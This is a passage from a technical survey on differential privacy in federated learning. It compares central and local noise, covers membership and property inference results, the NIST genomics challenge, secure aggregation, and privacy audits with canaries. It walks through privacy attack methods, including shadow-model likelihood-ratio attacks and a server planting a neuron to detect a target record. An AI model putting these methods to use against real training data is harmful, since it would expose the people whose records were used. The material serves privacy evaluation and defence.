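In the same year, Naseri and colleagues reported that central noise at a stated epsilon of 5.8 stopped the same attack with four participants and left models 45% to 70% accurate. Two researchers worked on both papers, and the printed algorithms are nearly identical, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the different results.

The models and data differ. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence, so an error in a weight can build up. It is also larger than the shopping-records network, which has about 1.3 million parameters. But the shopping-records network is already far above the break-even size for four participants, so it shouldn't have learned much either.

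How the researchers chose epsilon may matter more. In the four-participant experiments, they searched for a value that kept the model accurate enough. *CERBERUS* describes no such search for its membership test. If they used a strict epsilon in that test and a lenient one in the four-participant experiments, both results could be correct.

The most likely explanation is still that the four-participant server added far less noise than an epsilon of 5.8 requires. Strong noise would explain the failure in *CERBERUS*, so only the four-participant model's success needs explaining. Training both models with the same $z$, number of rounds and accountant would settle the question.

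The need for a defence differed too. With four organisations and no defence, the attack on the security data was right 58% of the time, the same rate as the attack on photographs after the server had added noise. The security data may leak less because it has so many records, about 35 million events. A small federation should therefore measure the leak before giving up much accuracy to reduce it, although one weak attack doesn't rule out a stronger one.

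### Inferring what a participant's photographs have in common

Besides inferring membership, an attacker might try to learn something about a participant's data as a whole, such as whether a hospital treats many people with an addiction. This is called property inference, and in theory, participant-level noise should limit it.

Naseri and colleagues tested this with an attack that Melis, Song and colleagues published in 2019. Between 5 and 30 participants trained a model to classify the gender of people in photographs. The attacker tried to infer whether a target's photographs included people of a particular race. It computed example updates from photographs with and without that property, trained a second model to tell them apart, and applied that model to the updates from the federation.

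The results below give the attack's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Participants | Model accuracy, no noise | Model accuracy, epsilon 8.1 | Model accuracy, epsilon 4.7 | Attack AUC, no noise | Attack AUC, epsilon 8.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 85% | 59% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 89% | 83% | 57% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
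| 15 | 88% | 82% | 54% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 87% | 79% | 53% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 85% | 77% | 53% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 81% | 73% | 51% | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The researchers started at an epsilon of 4.7, where the model was close to useless for a task with two possible answers, and raised it until the model converged at 8.1. The attack also worked at that setting. With 5 to 20 participants, the noise lowered the model's accuracy by 5 to 8 points and the attack's AUC by at most 0.03. The researchers found no setting that stopped the attack and left an acceptable model. With 25 or more participants, the attack failed without any noise.

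An epsilon of 8.1 is too weak to guarantee protection against this attack. The attacker compares two versions of the target's data, which can change the sum by up to $2S$. With Gaussian noise and a delta of $10^{-5}$, the guarantee then allows an AUC of up to 0.99, more than the attack achieved without a defence. With an epsilon of 4.7, the limit would still be 0.93.

Oddly, the accuracy loss also did not shrink when the number of participants rose from five to 30, though it should have become much smaller if the server divides the noise by that number. At an epsilon of 8.1 the loss grew from 5 points to 8, and at 4.7 it stayed at 30 to 34 points. Splitting the same photographs among more participants made learning harder, but the undefended model had that problem as well.

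This may be because the code, like the printed algorithm, added noise to the average without dividing it by the number of participants. If so, adding participants would not have reduced the noise, and these results are poor evidence about how many participants central noise needs. They still show a case where the model worked but the noise failed to protect a property.

### What millions of phones can afford

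The best published results at the large end come from Google's keyboard. Daly and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, state privacy budgets in zCDP (zero-concentrated differential privacy), another way of measuring privacy loss. For Gaussian noise it equals $\mu^2/2$, so it converts directly to the other measures:

| English keyboard model | zCDP | $\mu$ | Epsilon at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ | Best accuracy of an attack on one phone's participation |
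|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier production model | 0.641 | 1.13 | 5.1 | 71% |
| New model | 0.215 | 0.66 | 2.7 | 63% |

At a delta of $10^{-10}$, which Google has used for its keyboard models, epsilon is 7.5 for the old model and 4.1 for the new one. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast with the new model as with the old one and changed its suggestions about as often. So Google cut the zCDP to a third without a noticeable loss of quality.

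The largest models that Google has trained on its new system have 10 million parameters. At that size, with the noise multiplier of 5.16 that Daly and colleagues report for an English model, the fresh noise in one round is about $2.5S$ long, where $S$ is the maximum length of a clipped update. The noise is therefore larger than the signal in every round, although part of it cancels in later rounds because Google uses correlated noise. Large models can evidently learn under these conditions, partly because each round combines data from 6,500 phones.

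The total number of phones also matters. The English model drew on 11.8 million uploads, so no phone had to contribute to more than three of the first 5,000 rounds. A hospital that joined all 5,000 rounds, with independent noise at the same $z$, would have a $\mu$ of about 14, and an attacker could tell almost with certainty that it had taken part.

Google's older system let each phone contribute up to eight times in 5,000 rounds, with as few as 561 rounds between contributions. The new system collects the data before training starts, so it can space each phone's contributions at least 1,822 rounds apart. The noise multiplier needed for a zCDP of 0.232 fell from 9.54 to 5.16. Daly and colleagues also find that the ratio of participants to noise drops suddenly whenever the run becomes long enough for a phone to take part once more, and they recommend stopping just before that happens. When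 the participants are four hospitals that take part in every round, each additional round adds another contribution from every hospital, so such a drop occurs every round.

To have as little noise in the average as Google's English model, the four hospitals would need a $z$ of about 0.003. A single round would then have a $\mu$ of about 315, which gives effectively no privacy.

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every language model that Google had trained on users' data and was using in its keyboard had a differential privacy guarantee. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports that Microsoft has also updated language models for its SwiftKey keyboard on typing data with differential privacy. Participant-level protection is practical for phones, but hospitals need other remedies.

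### What hospitals have tried

Protecting whole institutions is still an explicit goal of recent work such as *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a design for banks and hospitals. Other medical projects settle for a large epsilon. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that an epsilon below 1 typically gives an AUC of about 0.5, so the model can't tell patients at high risk from those at low risk. The framework uses an epsilon of about 13.4.

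The stated reason for this choice is that the noise only has to stop the server from reconstructing exact inputs, not protect against an attacker with unlimited computing power. That may be a reasonable aim, but it leaves out membership inference, which doesn't require reconstructing anything. If the noise is Gaussian and delta is $10^{-5}$, an epsilon of 13.4 allows a membership guess to be right 89% of the time.

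Recruiting more hospitals is the obvious remedy, but it could be difficult. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on federations of organisations and found that projects most often failed during negotiations over matters such as infrastructure costs, privacy and incentives. Going from four members to several hundred would multiply those negotiations. It may also make training harder, since *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) finds that performance declines as the number of institutions grows.

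### Hiding patients instead of hospitals

If the hospitals trust the server, they can use central noise to protect each patient rather than each hospital. In every round, each hospital computes one gradient per patient, clips each gradient to length $S$, and sends the sum. The server adds up these sums, adds noise once to the result with standard deviation $zS$, and divides by the total number of patients.

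The number of patients then replaces the number of participants in the calculation. Three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients have 10,000 in total. With a million parameters and $z = 7.9$, the noise has length $0.79S$, the same as for a federation of 10,000 phones. For many small federations, this change makes it possible for the model to learn.

Protecting individual patients instead of whole hospitals has several drawbacks. Hospitals can't do many steps of local training before sending an update, because one patient's influence would then no longer have a simple limit. The server sees only sums, so the hospitals must be trusted to clip correctly. Clipping also has to cover all of a patient's records together, or someone with ten visits gets much weaker protection. The guarantee no longer hides a hospital's participation or its mix of patients, which is probably acceptable when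 the hospitals have announced their collaboration and only need to hide who their patients are.

A small total number of patients can still be a problem. In *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy*, Banse, Kreischer and Oliva i Jürgens (2024) split the records of 120 patients among ten simulated hospitals. Each hospital added its own noise to protect individual records, and the model's accuracy didn't improve during training. On MNIST, the same method reached only 75% accuracy, compared with more than 95% without differential privacy.

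However, this test is too crude to show that record-level protection fails. Banse and colleagues divided epsilon equally among the 30 rounds, which wastes much of the privacy budget compared with a proper accountant, and they didn't tune their settings. Accuracy on MNIST was 75% whether epsilon was 10, 50 or 100. A tenfold larger epsilon should have raised accuracy if noise had been the main problem, so the cause may be the clipping or the low learning rate. With a trusted server, the hospitals would also have to add the noise only once instead of ten times.

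### Starting from a model that already works

Pretraining on public data reduces how much the model has to learn from private data. After a run of $T$ rounds, the independent noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{TS}{K\mu},$$

where $TS$ is the greatest distance the model can move during the run. If a pretrained model has to move only a tenth as far, it receives a tenth of the noise at the same epsilon.

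*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that pretraining improved both the privacy and the quality of Google's keyboard models. Google later used large language models to write imitation phone conversations and pretrained on those. Xu and Zhang write that, before any private training, this made next-word prediction 22.8% more accurate, in relative terms, than pretraining on web text did. After private training, the advantage was slight. Training on users' data still improved the models significantly, so public data weren't a full substitute.

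With only four hospitals, the noise may harm the model more than training on their private data improves it. At $K = 4$ and an epsilon of 5.8, the noise in each parameter is about a fifth of the distance that the whole model can move. The hospitals should therefore test the pretrained model without further training. If it performs as well as the federated model, they can use it without exposing any information about their patients.

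### Training fewer parameters

The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so freezing most of the model shortens it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a LoRA of rank 4 trains 8,000 parameters instead of a million, which makes the noise about 11 times shorter.

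Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, tested LoRA without differential privacy. Three participants fine-tuned language models on medical questions, with real clinical notes mixed in to measure memorization. LoRA made the updates 130 times smaller and cut the share of notes that the models could complete from their opening words by up to a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy.

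The LoRA's rank made a large difference to how much training text the model reproduced. In a test on pooled data, a model with a LoRA of rank 4 reproduced none of the notes that appeared ten times in its training data. At rank 1,024, it reproduced about half of them. Accuracy on medical questions was 51% at rank 4 and 53% at rank 1,024.

This is encouraging, but a model that can't reproduce a note may still reveal that the note was in its training data. LoRA alone provides no formal differential privacy guarantee, and Bossy and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which combining it with differential privacy noticeably reduced performance, even with large privacy budgets. One difficulty is that the model multiplies LoRA's two noisy matrices together, which also multiplies their errors.

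LoRA also doesn't make participant-level protection practical for four hospitals. Reducing the trainable parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model by a factor of 130 still leaves about 54 million. At an epsilon of 5.8 with four participants, the noise vector would be roughly 1,450 times as long as the signal. If the same hospitals instead protected 10,000 individual patients through a trusted server, the noise vector would be about 0.6 times as long as the signal.

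## Do participants who add their own noise get the same protection?

No, participants who add their own noise get a different kind of protection. Local noise hides single records from everyone, including the server, while central noise hides whole participants, but not from the server. Their epsilons therefore can't be compared. In one test with four participants, local noise made a strong attack by the server nearly useless. In a public contest on plant genomes, it gave little protection at the epsilons that left the models usable.

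### How noisy training works inside a participant

The usual method is DP-SGD, the algorithm for pooled data from which central noise in federated learning developed. Each hospital runs it on its own patients:

1. It draws a random batch of its records.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It scales down any gradient longer than $S$ to length $S$.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zS$ to every parameter of the sum, and divides by the expected batch size.
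5. It moves its copy of the model one step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats from step 1.
6. After a set number of steps, it sends its model update to the server.

The update depends on the records only through the noisy sums, so the server learns no more from it than the guarantee allows. This holds even if the server sends a manipulated model, because the hospital clips every gradient regardless of the model. The hospital's privacy accounting has to include the steps from all rounds.

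Central noise can also protect single patients, but then the hospitals have to contact the server after every training step. If each hospital instead adds its own noise with DP-SGD, it can take many steps between rounds. Selecting the patients in each batch at random also strengthens the protection, because the hospital can keep secret which patients were selected.

The cost is extra noise. Take four hospitals with 1,000 patients each that use all their records in every step, take one step per round, and train for 100 rounds. At an epsilon of 5.8 and a delta of $10^{-5}$, $z$ is about 7.9 in each case:

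| Method | What it hides | From whom | Noise per parameter in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central noise, participant-level | A whole hospital | Other hospitals and outsiders | $2.0S$ |
| Central noise, record-level | One patient | Other hospitals and outsiders | $0.002S$ |
| Local noise, record-level | One patient | Everyone, including the server | $0.004S$ |

($S$ limits a hospital's whole update in the first row and one patient's gradient in the others.)

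With four hospitals, local noise makes the average only twice as noisy as central noise that protects the same patients would, because the hospitals' noise partly cancels. In general, the factor is the square root of the number of participants. For 10,000 phones it would be 100, so local noise suits a small federation much better than a large one.

The server is the best-placed attacker in this example. It receives each hospital's update with only that hospital's noise added, and can guess whether a patient was in the data with at most 74% accuracy. Another hospital sees only the average, which includes noise from three hospitals besides its own, and can guess with at most 64% accuracy.

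### Why converting one epsilon into the other fails

A hospital that hides each patient with an epsilon of 5.8 has not hidden itself. Its 1,000 patients together can shift the model far more than one of them can. To get a guarantee for the whole hospital, one can use group privacy, which applies the definition repeatedly and removes one record each time. For $k$ records, epsilon becomes $k\varepsilon$ and delta becomes

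$$\delta\,\big(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + e^{2\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\big).$$

Naseri and colleagues, who tested both local and central noise, used a record-level epsilon of 8.6 with a delta of $10^{-5}$. For two records, the formula gives an epsilon of 17.2 and a delta of 0.05. For three records, delta is about 295. Delta is an allowance on a probability, so a value above 1 permits any outcome, and the guarantee for three records is empty.

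Working with $\mu$ avoids the rapid growth in delta, but the guarantee is still too weak to protect a whole hospital. In the example above, each patient has a $\mu$ of 1.27, so a hospital of 1,000 patients has a $\mu$ of up to 1,270. Van Dijk and Nguyen's more favourable rule for small random batches, under which $\mu$ grows with the square root of the group size, would still give 40. Even with a $\mu$ of 40, an attacker could be practically certain whether the hospital took part.

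The noise may still give a hospital some protection in practice, but a test by Naseri and colleagues is discouraging. They ran their property inference attack, which tries to learn what a participant's photographs have in common, against local noise at an epsilon of 10.7. The model trained successfully, but the attack worked about as well as without noise. Local noise was especially ineffective when many of the target's photographs had the property, as one would expect if the noise hides only one photograph at a time.

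Conversely, participant-level central noise also protects single records, with at most twice the $\mu$, but only against attackers who don't see the updates before the server adds the noise. So neither guarantee implies the other, and comparing their epsilons isn't enough to tell which is safer.

### Four participants with local noise

Naseri and colleagues attacked local noise with the same 2019 attack, datasets and four participants as in their tests of central noise. This time they could include the server as an attacker, since local noise is supposed to work against it. The active server isolated its target by withholding the average. Each cell gives the result without a defence, then with local noise at an epsilon of 8.6:

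| Dataset | Model accuracy | Server, passive | Server, active | Participant, passive | Participant, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 82% → 68% | 84% → 58% | 91% → 53% | 73% → 52% | 75% → 55% |
| Purchase100 | 84% → 65% | 71% → 51% | 82% → 62% | 65% → 58% | 68% → 54% |
| Texas100 | 56% → 48% | 65% → 55% | 71% → 59% | 62% → 56% | 66% → 58% |

The drop from 91% to 53% on CIFAR100 is the largest in the table, but it slightly overstates the protection, because the passive server was right 58% of the time. The server's accuracy with the better attack on each dataset was 58% to 62%. That is still a large reduction, and central noise offers no guarantee against the server.

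Local and central noise protected about equally well against attacks by another participant. The better attack on each dataset scored 55% to 58% with local noise and 54% to 58% with central noise. Compared with central noise, local noise made the model five points less accurate on Purchase100 and three points more accurate on Texas100, and the two were within a point on CIFAR100. These differences are too small and inconsistent to favour either method.

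The local epsilon of 8.6 is more informative about the server than the central epsilon of 5.8 was about participants. If the noise follows the Gaussian curve, an epsilon of 8.6 limits the accuracy of guessing whether a record was in the data to about 81%. Without the defence, the server guessed correctly 91% of the time on CIFAR100, so the guarantee alone requires a drop of about ten points. This assumes that the researchers calculated 8.6 correctly for the whole run, which needs checking because their central epsilon doesn't match the settings they printed.

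A cleverer server might do better than 62%. In *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, the server plants a neuron that responds only to the target record. The participants in that study scrambled their data before training instead of using DP-SGD, so the server generated many scrambled copies of the target and trained the neuron to recognise them. At epsilons of 5 and above, where the models were still acceptably accurate, the server was right at least 77% of the time, rising to about 99% from an epsilon of 9. At epsilons of 3 to 4, its minimum accuracy ranged from 58% to 67% across datasets.

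Those percentages don't carry over to DP-SGD. At an epsilon of 5 and a delta of $10^{-5}$, Gaussian noise limits any attack to about 71% accuracy, so 77% would be impossible. Correct privacy accounting already includes every round, so a server can't exceed the limit for the total epsilon by averaging the noisy gradients over many rounds, although the paper argues that this could get around DP-SGD. The server could still get much closer to the limit than the 2019 attack did, because a neuron that responds to only one record comes near the worst case on which the accounting is based.

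### Similar attack results at very different epsilons

*Assessing Differentially Private Deep Learning with Membership Inference* (2020), by Bernau, Grassal and colleagues at SAP and the University of Waterloo, compared the two kinds of noise outside federated learning, in models trained on pooled data. They use "central noise" to mean DP-SGD or a close variant, applied by whoever holds the whole dataset. Their local noise alters each record before training. For hospital records made up of yes-or-no features, it randomly flips some of them.

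They then increased each kind of noise until Nasr and colleagues' attack did no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.5. The epsilons at that point were:

| Data | Epsilon with local noise | Epsilon with central noise |
|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 6,382 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Shopping records | 60 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Researchers' collaboration networks | 2,000 | 1.7 |
| Photographs of faces | 6,250 | 1.5 to 2.1 |

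The local epsilons are so large because each feature's epsilon adds to the total. A hospital record had up to 6,382 features, each with an epsilon of 1, so about 27% of the feature values were flipped. The total describes the worst case, in which two patients differ in every feature. If two patients differ in only 40 features, the epsilon for that pair is 40.

The local guarantee also limits what someone could learn from the scrambled records themselves, but the attacker in this test saw only a model trained on them. An attacker who obtained the records might do far better. Local noise at an epsilon of 6,382 guarantees practically nothing, while central noise at 0.9 limits every possible attack on the model to about 55% accuracy, so the test doesn't show that the two are equally safe.

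Some of the central models also learned so little from their training data that a failed attack on them is only weak evidence for the defence. At an epsilon of 0.3, the model trained to distinguish 300 hospital procedures classified only 2% of its own training records correctly.

Neither kind of noise consistently gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to the attack. Central noise did better on the photographs, and local noise did better on shopping records with 10 or 20 customer groups. Bernau and colleagues conclude that epsilon alone is a poor basis for choosing between the two, and they recommend also reporting how well an actual attack succeeds. That is sensible as long as the attack result doesn't replace the privacy guarantee. They left federated learning to future work, so their results don't show which method four hospitals should choose.

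### The NIST genomics challenge

In 2025 NIST invited the public to attack federated models trained on genetic data. The exercise was meant to explore how participants can protect themselves with noise when the server is "untrusted and potentially compromised" (NIST, 2025), so it tests local rather than central noise. In the first problem, the models predicted soybean seed coat colour from the plant's genes.

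*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026), written by a contestant, is the fullest published analysis. Four participants each trained a neural network on data from plants with 125,767 gene variants. NIST prepared three versions of each model, one with no noise, one with an epsilon of 200 and one with an epsilon of 10. The attacker was the server, which could send records to each model and read its predictions but couldn't inspect its parameters. One participant helped the server by revealing which records were its own.

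For each of 73 challenge records, the attacker had to say which participant had trained on it, if any. Random answers would be right about 26% of the time. (The usual baseline of 50% doesn't apply, because there were more than two possible answers.)

De Carvalho Bertoli's attack combined several weak signals:

1. Seven standard attack models each estimated the probability that a record was a member. They learned from a pool of possible members and a pool of certain non-members, so some of their training labels were wrong.
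2. The server also computed the participant's error on the record.
3. An eighth model learned to combine these eight numbers, using the helper's records, for which the server knew the right answers.
4. The server adjusted this model to each of the other participants with records that it knew were not theirs.

The results were:

| | No noise | Epsilon 200 | Epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 73 | 39 | 28 | 18 |
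| Score | 53.4% | 38.4% | 24.7% |
| Best score by any other entry | 30.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |

At an epsilon of 10, no entry clearly beat chance, and some scored far below it. At 200, the winning attack still beat chance, which would give about 19 correct answers. But 73 records are too few for precise comparisons. By an ordinary two-sample test, a drop as large as the one from 39 to 28 would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The models without noise also used a different optimiser and normalisation method, so noise may not explain the whole difference.

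De Carvalho Bertoli also measured how many members the attack could find with few false alarms. This was possible only for the helper, whose 13 members and 103 non-members were all known. With a false-positive rate of at most 1%, which allows one mistake, the attack found this many members:

| | No noise | Epsilon 200 | Epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined attack | 6 of 13 (46.2%) | 4 of 13 (30.8%) | 0 of 13 |
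| Attack based on the error alone | 12 of 13 (92.3%) | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

In the second row, an epsilon of 200 completely stopped the simpler attack, which had been the stronger of the two without noise. A federation that tested its defence with only that attack would have concluded that its patients were safe.

With only 13 members, though, these rates are very rough. Four out of 13 is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 61%, and zero out of 13 is compatible with a true rate above 20%. The test also gave the attacker an advantage, because the model that combined the signals was trained and tested on the same participant. In a real attack, the server would not have membership labels for its victims.

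### Did an epsilon of 10 work?

NIST's own account is less favourable to the defence. Christine Task of Knexus Research, which worked on the challenge, presented the results in NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026). She reported that the most successful membership attacks worked about equally well against models with an epsilon of 10, an epsilon of 200 and no noise. The best attack on the most vulnerable participant succeeded 80% of the time. While preparing the models, her team found that membership attacks still worked at noise levels well above those that made a model useless for its task.

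This is hard to reconcile with scores that fall to the level of chance at an epsilon of 10. Task may have looked at the worst result for a single participant, whereas the contest scores average over all 73 records. An attack could do well against one small participant and still have a poor overall score. Her slides don't define the 80% success rate or give the epsilon at which it occurred, so this explanation is a guess. NIST has since released its software and the soybean data, and a rerun that reports each participant separately could resolve the conflict. Until then, the challenge doesn't show that an epsilon of 10 is safe. The guarantee doesn't either, since Gaussian noise at that level permits 84% accuracy in a yes-or-no guess.

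The damage to the models is clearer. De Carvalho Bertoli ran a separate simulation in which four participants trained together for 50 rounds, with 1, 5 or 20 passes through their data per round. The final accuracy on new plants was:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No noise | about 93% |
| Epsilon 200, 1 or 5 passes | 83% to 85% |
| Epsilon 200, 20 passes | 80% |
| Epsilon 10 | 16% to 47% |

Random guessing among four colours would be right about 25% of the time, so the model learned little or nothing at an epsilon of 10. The simulation divided the plants evenly and at random, which makes training easier than it would be for real hospitals with different patients. It also used different models from the contest, so readers can't match its accuracy figures with the attack scores.

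Genetic data are an especially hard case. Noise does the least harm when there are many people and few features, but a hospital may have only 50 to 100 patients with a given condition and millions of genetic features for each. The challenge participants had roughly 50 to 200 plants each. Extra parameters make the noise more harmful without adding protection, so a model could plausibly become useless before the attacks stop working. Task recommends drastically reducing the number of features before training, which would allow a smaller epsilon.

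The challenge also showed how much depends on the attacker's skill. Contestants tried to reconstruct genes from the updates in a second problem, which used dog genomes. Accuracy had stayed below 10% in the soybean version of that task. NIST then gave the dog problem separately to the AI model Claude and to the research organisation MITRE. By handling the format of the genetic data properly, they recovered up to 40% of the genes that identify individual dogs. The result was the same with epsilon at 20, with epsilon at 200, and without noise.

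None of these figures measure central noise. Under central noise, the soybean participants would have sent the server models without noise, so the closest figure for an attack by a dishonest server is the 53.4% in the column without noise.

### Sharing the noise through secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets participants get the lower noise of the central method without showing the server their separate updates. In the best-known protocol, which Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number for every parameter. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose hospitals A and B have the values 3 and 5 and agree on the number 40. A sends 43 and B sends −35. The server can't learn anything from either message alone, but the two add up to 8, the sum of the original values. With four hospitals there are six pairs,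 and all the secret numbers cancel in the total.

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but it doesn't protect the total. Naseri and colleagues point out that under encrypted aggregation in general, an attacker can still make inferences from the combined model. The server then has roughly the same information as a participant. In Nasr and colleagues' tests with four participants, a passive participant's attack was 4 to 12 points less accurate than a passive server's, so secure aggregation alone might lower the server's accuracy by about that much.

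The participants therefore add noise as well. If there are $K$ of them and the total needs noise with standard deviation $zS$, each adds independent noise with standard deviation

$$\frac{zS}{\sqrt{K}}$$

to its clipped update before masking it. The server then sees only the sum, with the same noise that a trusted server would have added. A dishonest server might try to isolate one hospital by sending the other three a broken model that makes their updates zero. The sum would then contain only the target's update, but it would still contain everyone's noise.

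In small groups, the weak point is that each participant knows its own share of the noise and can subtract it. If $m$ participants pool what they know, $\mu$ rises by a factor of $\sqrt{K/(K-m)}$. For four hospitals that aim for a participant-level epsilon of 5.8 over 100 rounds:

| Hospitals working together against another | $\mu$ | Epsilon at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ | Best accuracy of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
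| None (the server alone) | 1.27 | 5.8 | 74% |
| 1 | 1.46 | about 7 | 77% |
| 2 | 1.79 | about 9 | 81% |
| 3 | 2.53 | about 13 | 90% |

In a federation of 1,000, three curious participants would raise $\mu$ by only 0.15%. If a trusted server added the noise, the four hospitals wouldn't have this problem, because none of them would know any of the noise. When each hospital adds a share of the noise, one that drops out or skips its share without telling the others also weakens everyone's protection. With ordinary local noise, a hospital's guarantee depends only on the noise it adds itself.

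To keep the epsilon at 5.8 even if the other three work together, each hospital would have to add the full $zS$ of noise, which doubles the noise in the total. Secure aggregation would then no longer let the hospitals add less noise.

Sharing the noise also doesn't make participant-level protection practical for four hospitals, because the average of their updates would still need noise of $2.0S$ per parameter. They could instead use secure aggregation to protect individual patients, with each hospital adding its share of the noise to the sum of its patients' clipped gradients. They would then need only the $0.002S$ of central noise, rather than $0.004S$ for local noise, without having to trust the server. But they would have to run the protocol after every training step and rely on one another to add their shares. For four hospitals, halving the noise may not be worth that trouble, and local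 noise is the simpler choice if they distrust the server.

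## Would a stronger attack overturn these results?

A stronger attack could overturn some of them. A correctly calculated epsilon limits how well any attack can do. But the encouraging results with four participants all came from one attack published in 2019, and Naseri and colleagues reported only its average accuracy. Newer attacks are much better at identifying particular records. A participant who joins every round also sees nearly everything an attacker sees in the strictest privacy tests. A literature search found no such test with four participants and central noise.

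### How accuracy near 50% can hide exposed people

Carlini and colleagues attacked image classifiers, each trained on 25,000 photographs. According to figures collected by Jebreel and colleagues, the attack identified 2.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. That is 550 photographs, with less than one false positive expected among 25,000 non-members. If the attacker labelled every other photograph a non-member, the attack's accuracy across both groups would be 51.1%. But almost all the photographs it labelled as members would be members, even if only 10% of the candidates were.

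The attack's accuracy in the four-participant experiments was 52% to 58%, but it could still have identified a few members reliably. Many researchers now follow Carlini and colleagues' advice to report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate instead of accuracy.

Even that measure can miss a serious leak. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows this with a deliberately absurd defence that publishes whether one particular person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attacker could identify that person with certainty, but the true-positive rate would be only 0.1%. Adding more people to the test would make the defence look even better. Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend measuring attack success on the most vulnerable records, or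 on planted records that imitate them.

### Likelihood-ratio attacks

The attack by Carlini and colleagues is called LiRA, short for likelihood ratio attack. It compares the target record with its own behaviour in other models:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the training data and trains many "shadow models", some with the target record and some without it.
2. It computes a score for the target in each shadow model, usually based on the model's error.
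3. It fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the target and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. It computes the target's score in the real model and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second. If the ratio is high enough, it answers "member".

Suppose a model gives the right answer for a typical patient with 95% confidence, whether or not that patient was in the training data. For a patient with a rare disease, its confidence is 90% if the patient was in the training data and 40% if not. An attack with a single 85% cut-off would call the typical patient a member in both cases. LiRA estimates how much each patient's score depends on membership, so it can disregard the typical patient's score and give the rare patient's score a lot of weight.

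Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning*, compared LiRA with a simple attack that looks only at how confident the model is. They trained classifiers for satellite images without adding noise:

| Training | Simple attack: AUC | Simple attack: members found at 0.1% false positives | LiRA: AUC | LiRA: members found at 0.1% false positives |
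|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 participants | 0.64 | 0% | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| 20 participants | 0.55 | 0% | 0.60 | 6.3% |
| 20 participants, each training alone | 0.52 | 0% | 0.54 | 5.3% |

In the last row, LiRA still found one member in nineteen, even though its AUC is close to the 0.5 of random guessing. The exact rates are uncertain because the datasets are small. With 10 participants, each model had only about 735 non-members, so a single false alarm would push the false-positive rate above 0.1%. The shadow models trained on images from the same collection, and a real attacker might not have such similar data.

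### Testing privacy with canaries

A privacy audit uses an attack to check how much a training procedure leaks. The auditor creates a canary, which is a record or update designed to be easy to detect, and trains many models with and without it. The attacker then guesses which models included the canary. Rearranging the definition of differential privacy turns its error rates into an empirical epsilon:

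$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}},\; \ln\frac{1-\text{FPR}-\delta}{1-\text{TPR}}\right\}.$$

If the attacker answers "member" for 200 of 1,000 models trained with the canary and 10 of 1,000 trained without it, the first term is $\ln(20\%/1\%)$, or about 3.0. Allowing for chance, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true epsilon is at least 2.3. If the proved epsilon were 1, the proof or the code would have to contain an error. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) gives such errors as one reason for the growing interest in audits.

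An empirical epsilon below the proved one is harder to interpret, because the attack may have been weak or the trials too few. Even a perfect attack would need tens of thousands of trials to show that epsilon is at least 10.

The empirical epsilon also depends on the false-positive rate. With Gaussian noise and a proved epsilon of 5.8, the best possible attack finds about 15% of members at 1% false positives, which gives an empirical epsilon of only 2.7. At 0.1% false positives, it would be about 3.5. Part of the gap between empirical and proved epsilons is therefore due to the proved value describing much rarer events than the test can observe.

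### An audit of federated training

Training thousands of models is impractical in a large federation. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, developed an audit that needs only one training run:

1. The auditor adds many canary participants. Each has its own random direction and sends an update of length $S$ in that direction whenever it takes part.
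2. After training, the auditor measures the cosine of the angle between each canary's direction and the final model. A cosine of zero means that they are at right angles.
3. The auditor fits a bell curve to these cosines and compares it with the curve for canaries that never took part. With $d$ parameters, that second curve has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$.
4. It calculates the epsilon that would separate the two curves at the chosen delta.

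The method relies on random directions in a large model being almost perpendicular. Each canary therefore barely interferes with the others or with the real updates, so 1,000 canaries provide about as much information as 1,000 separate tests.

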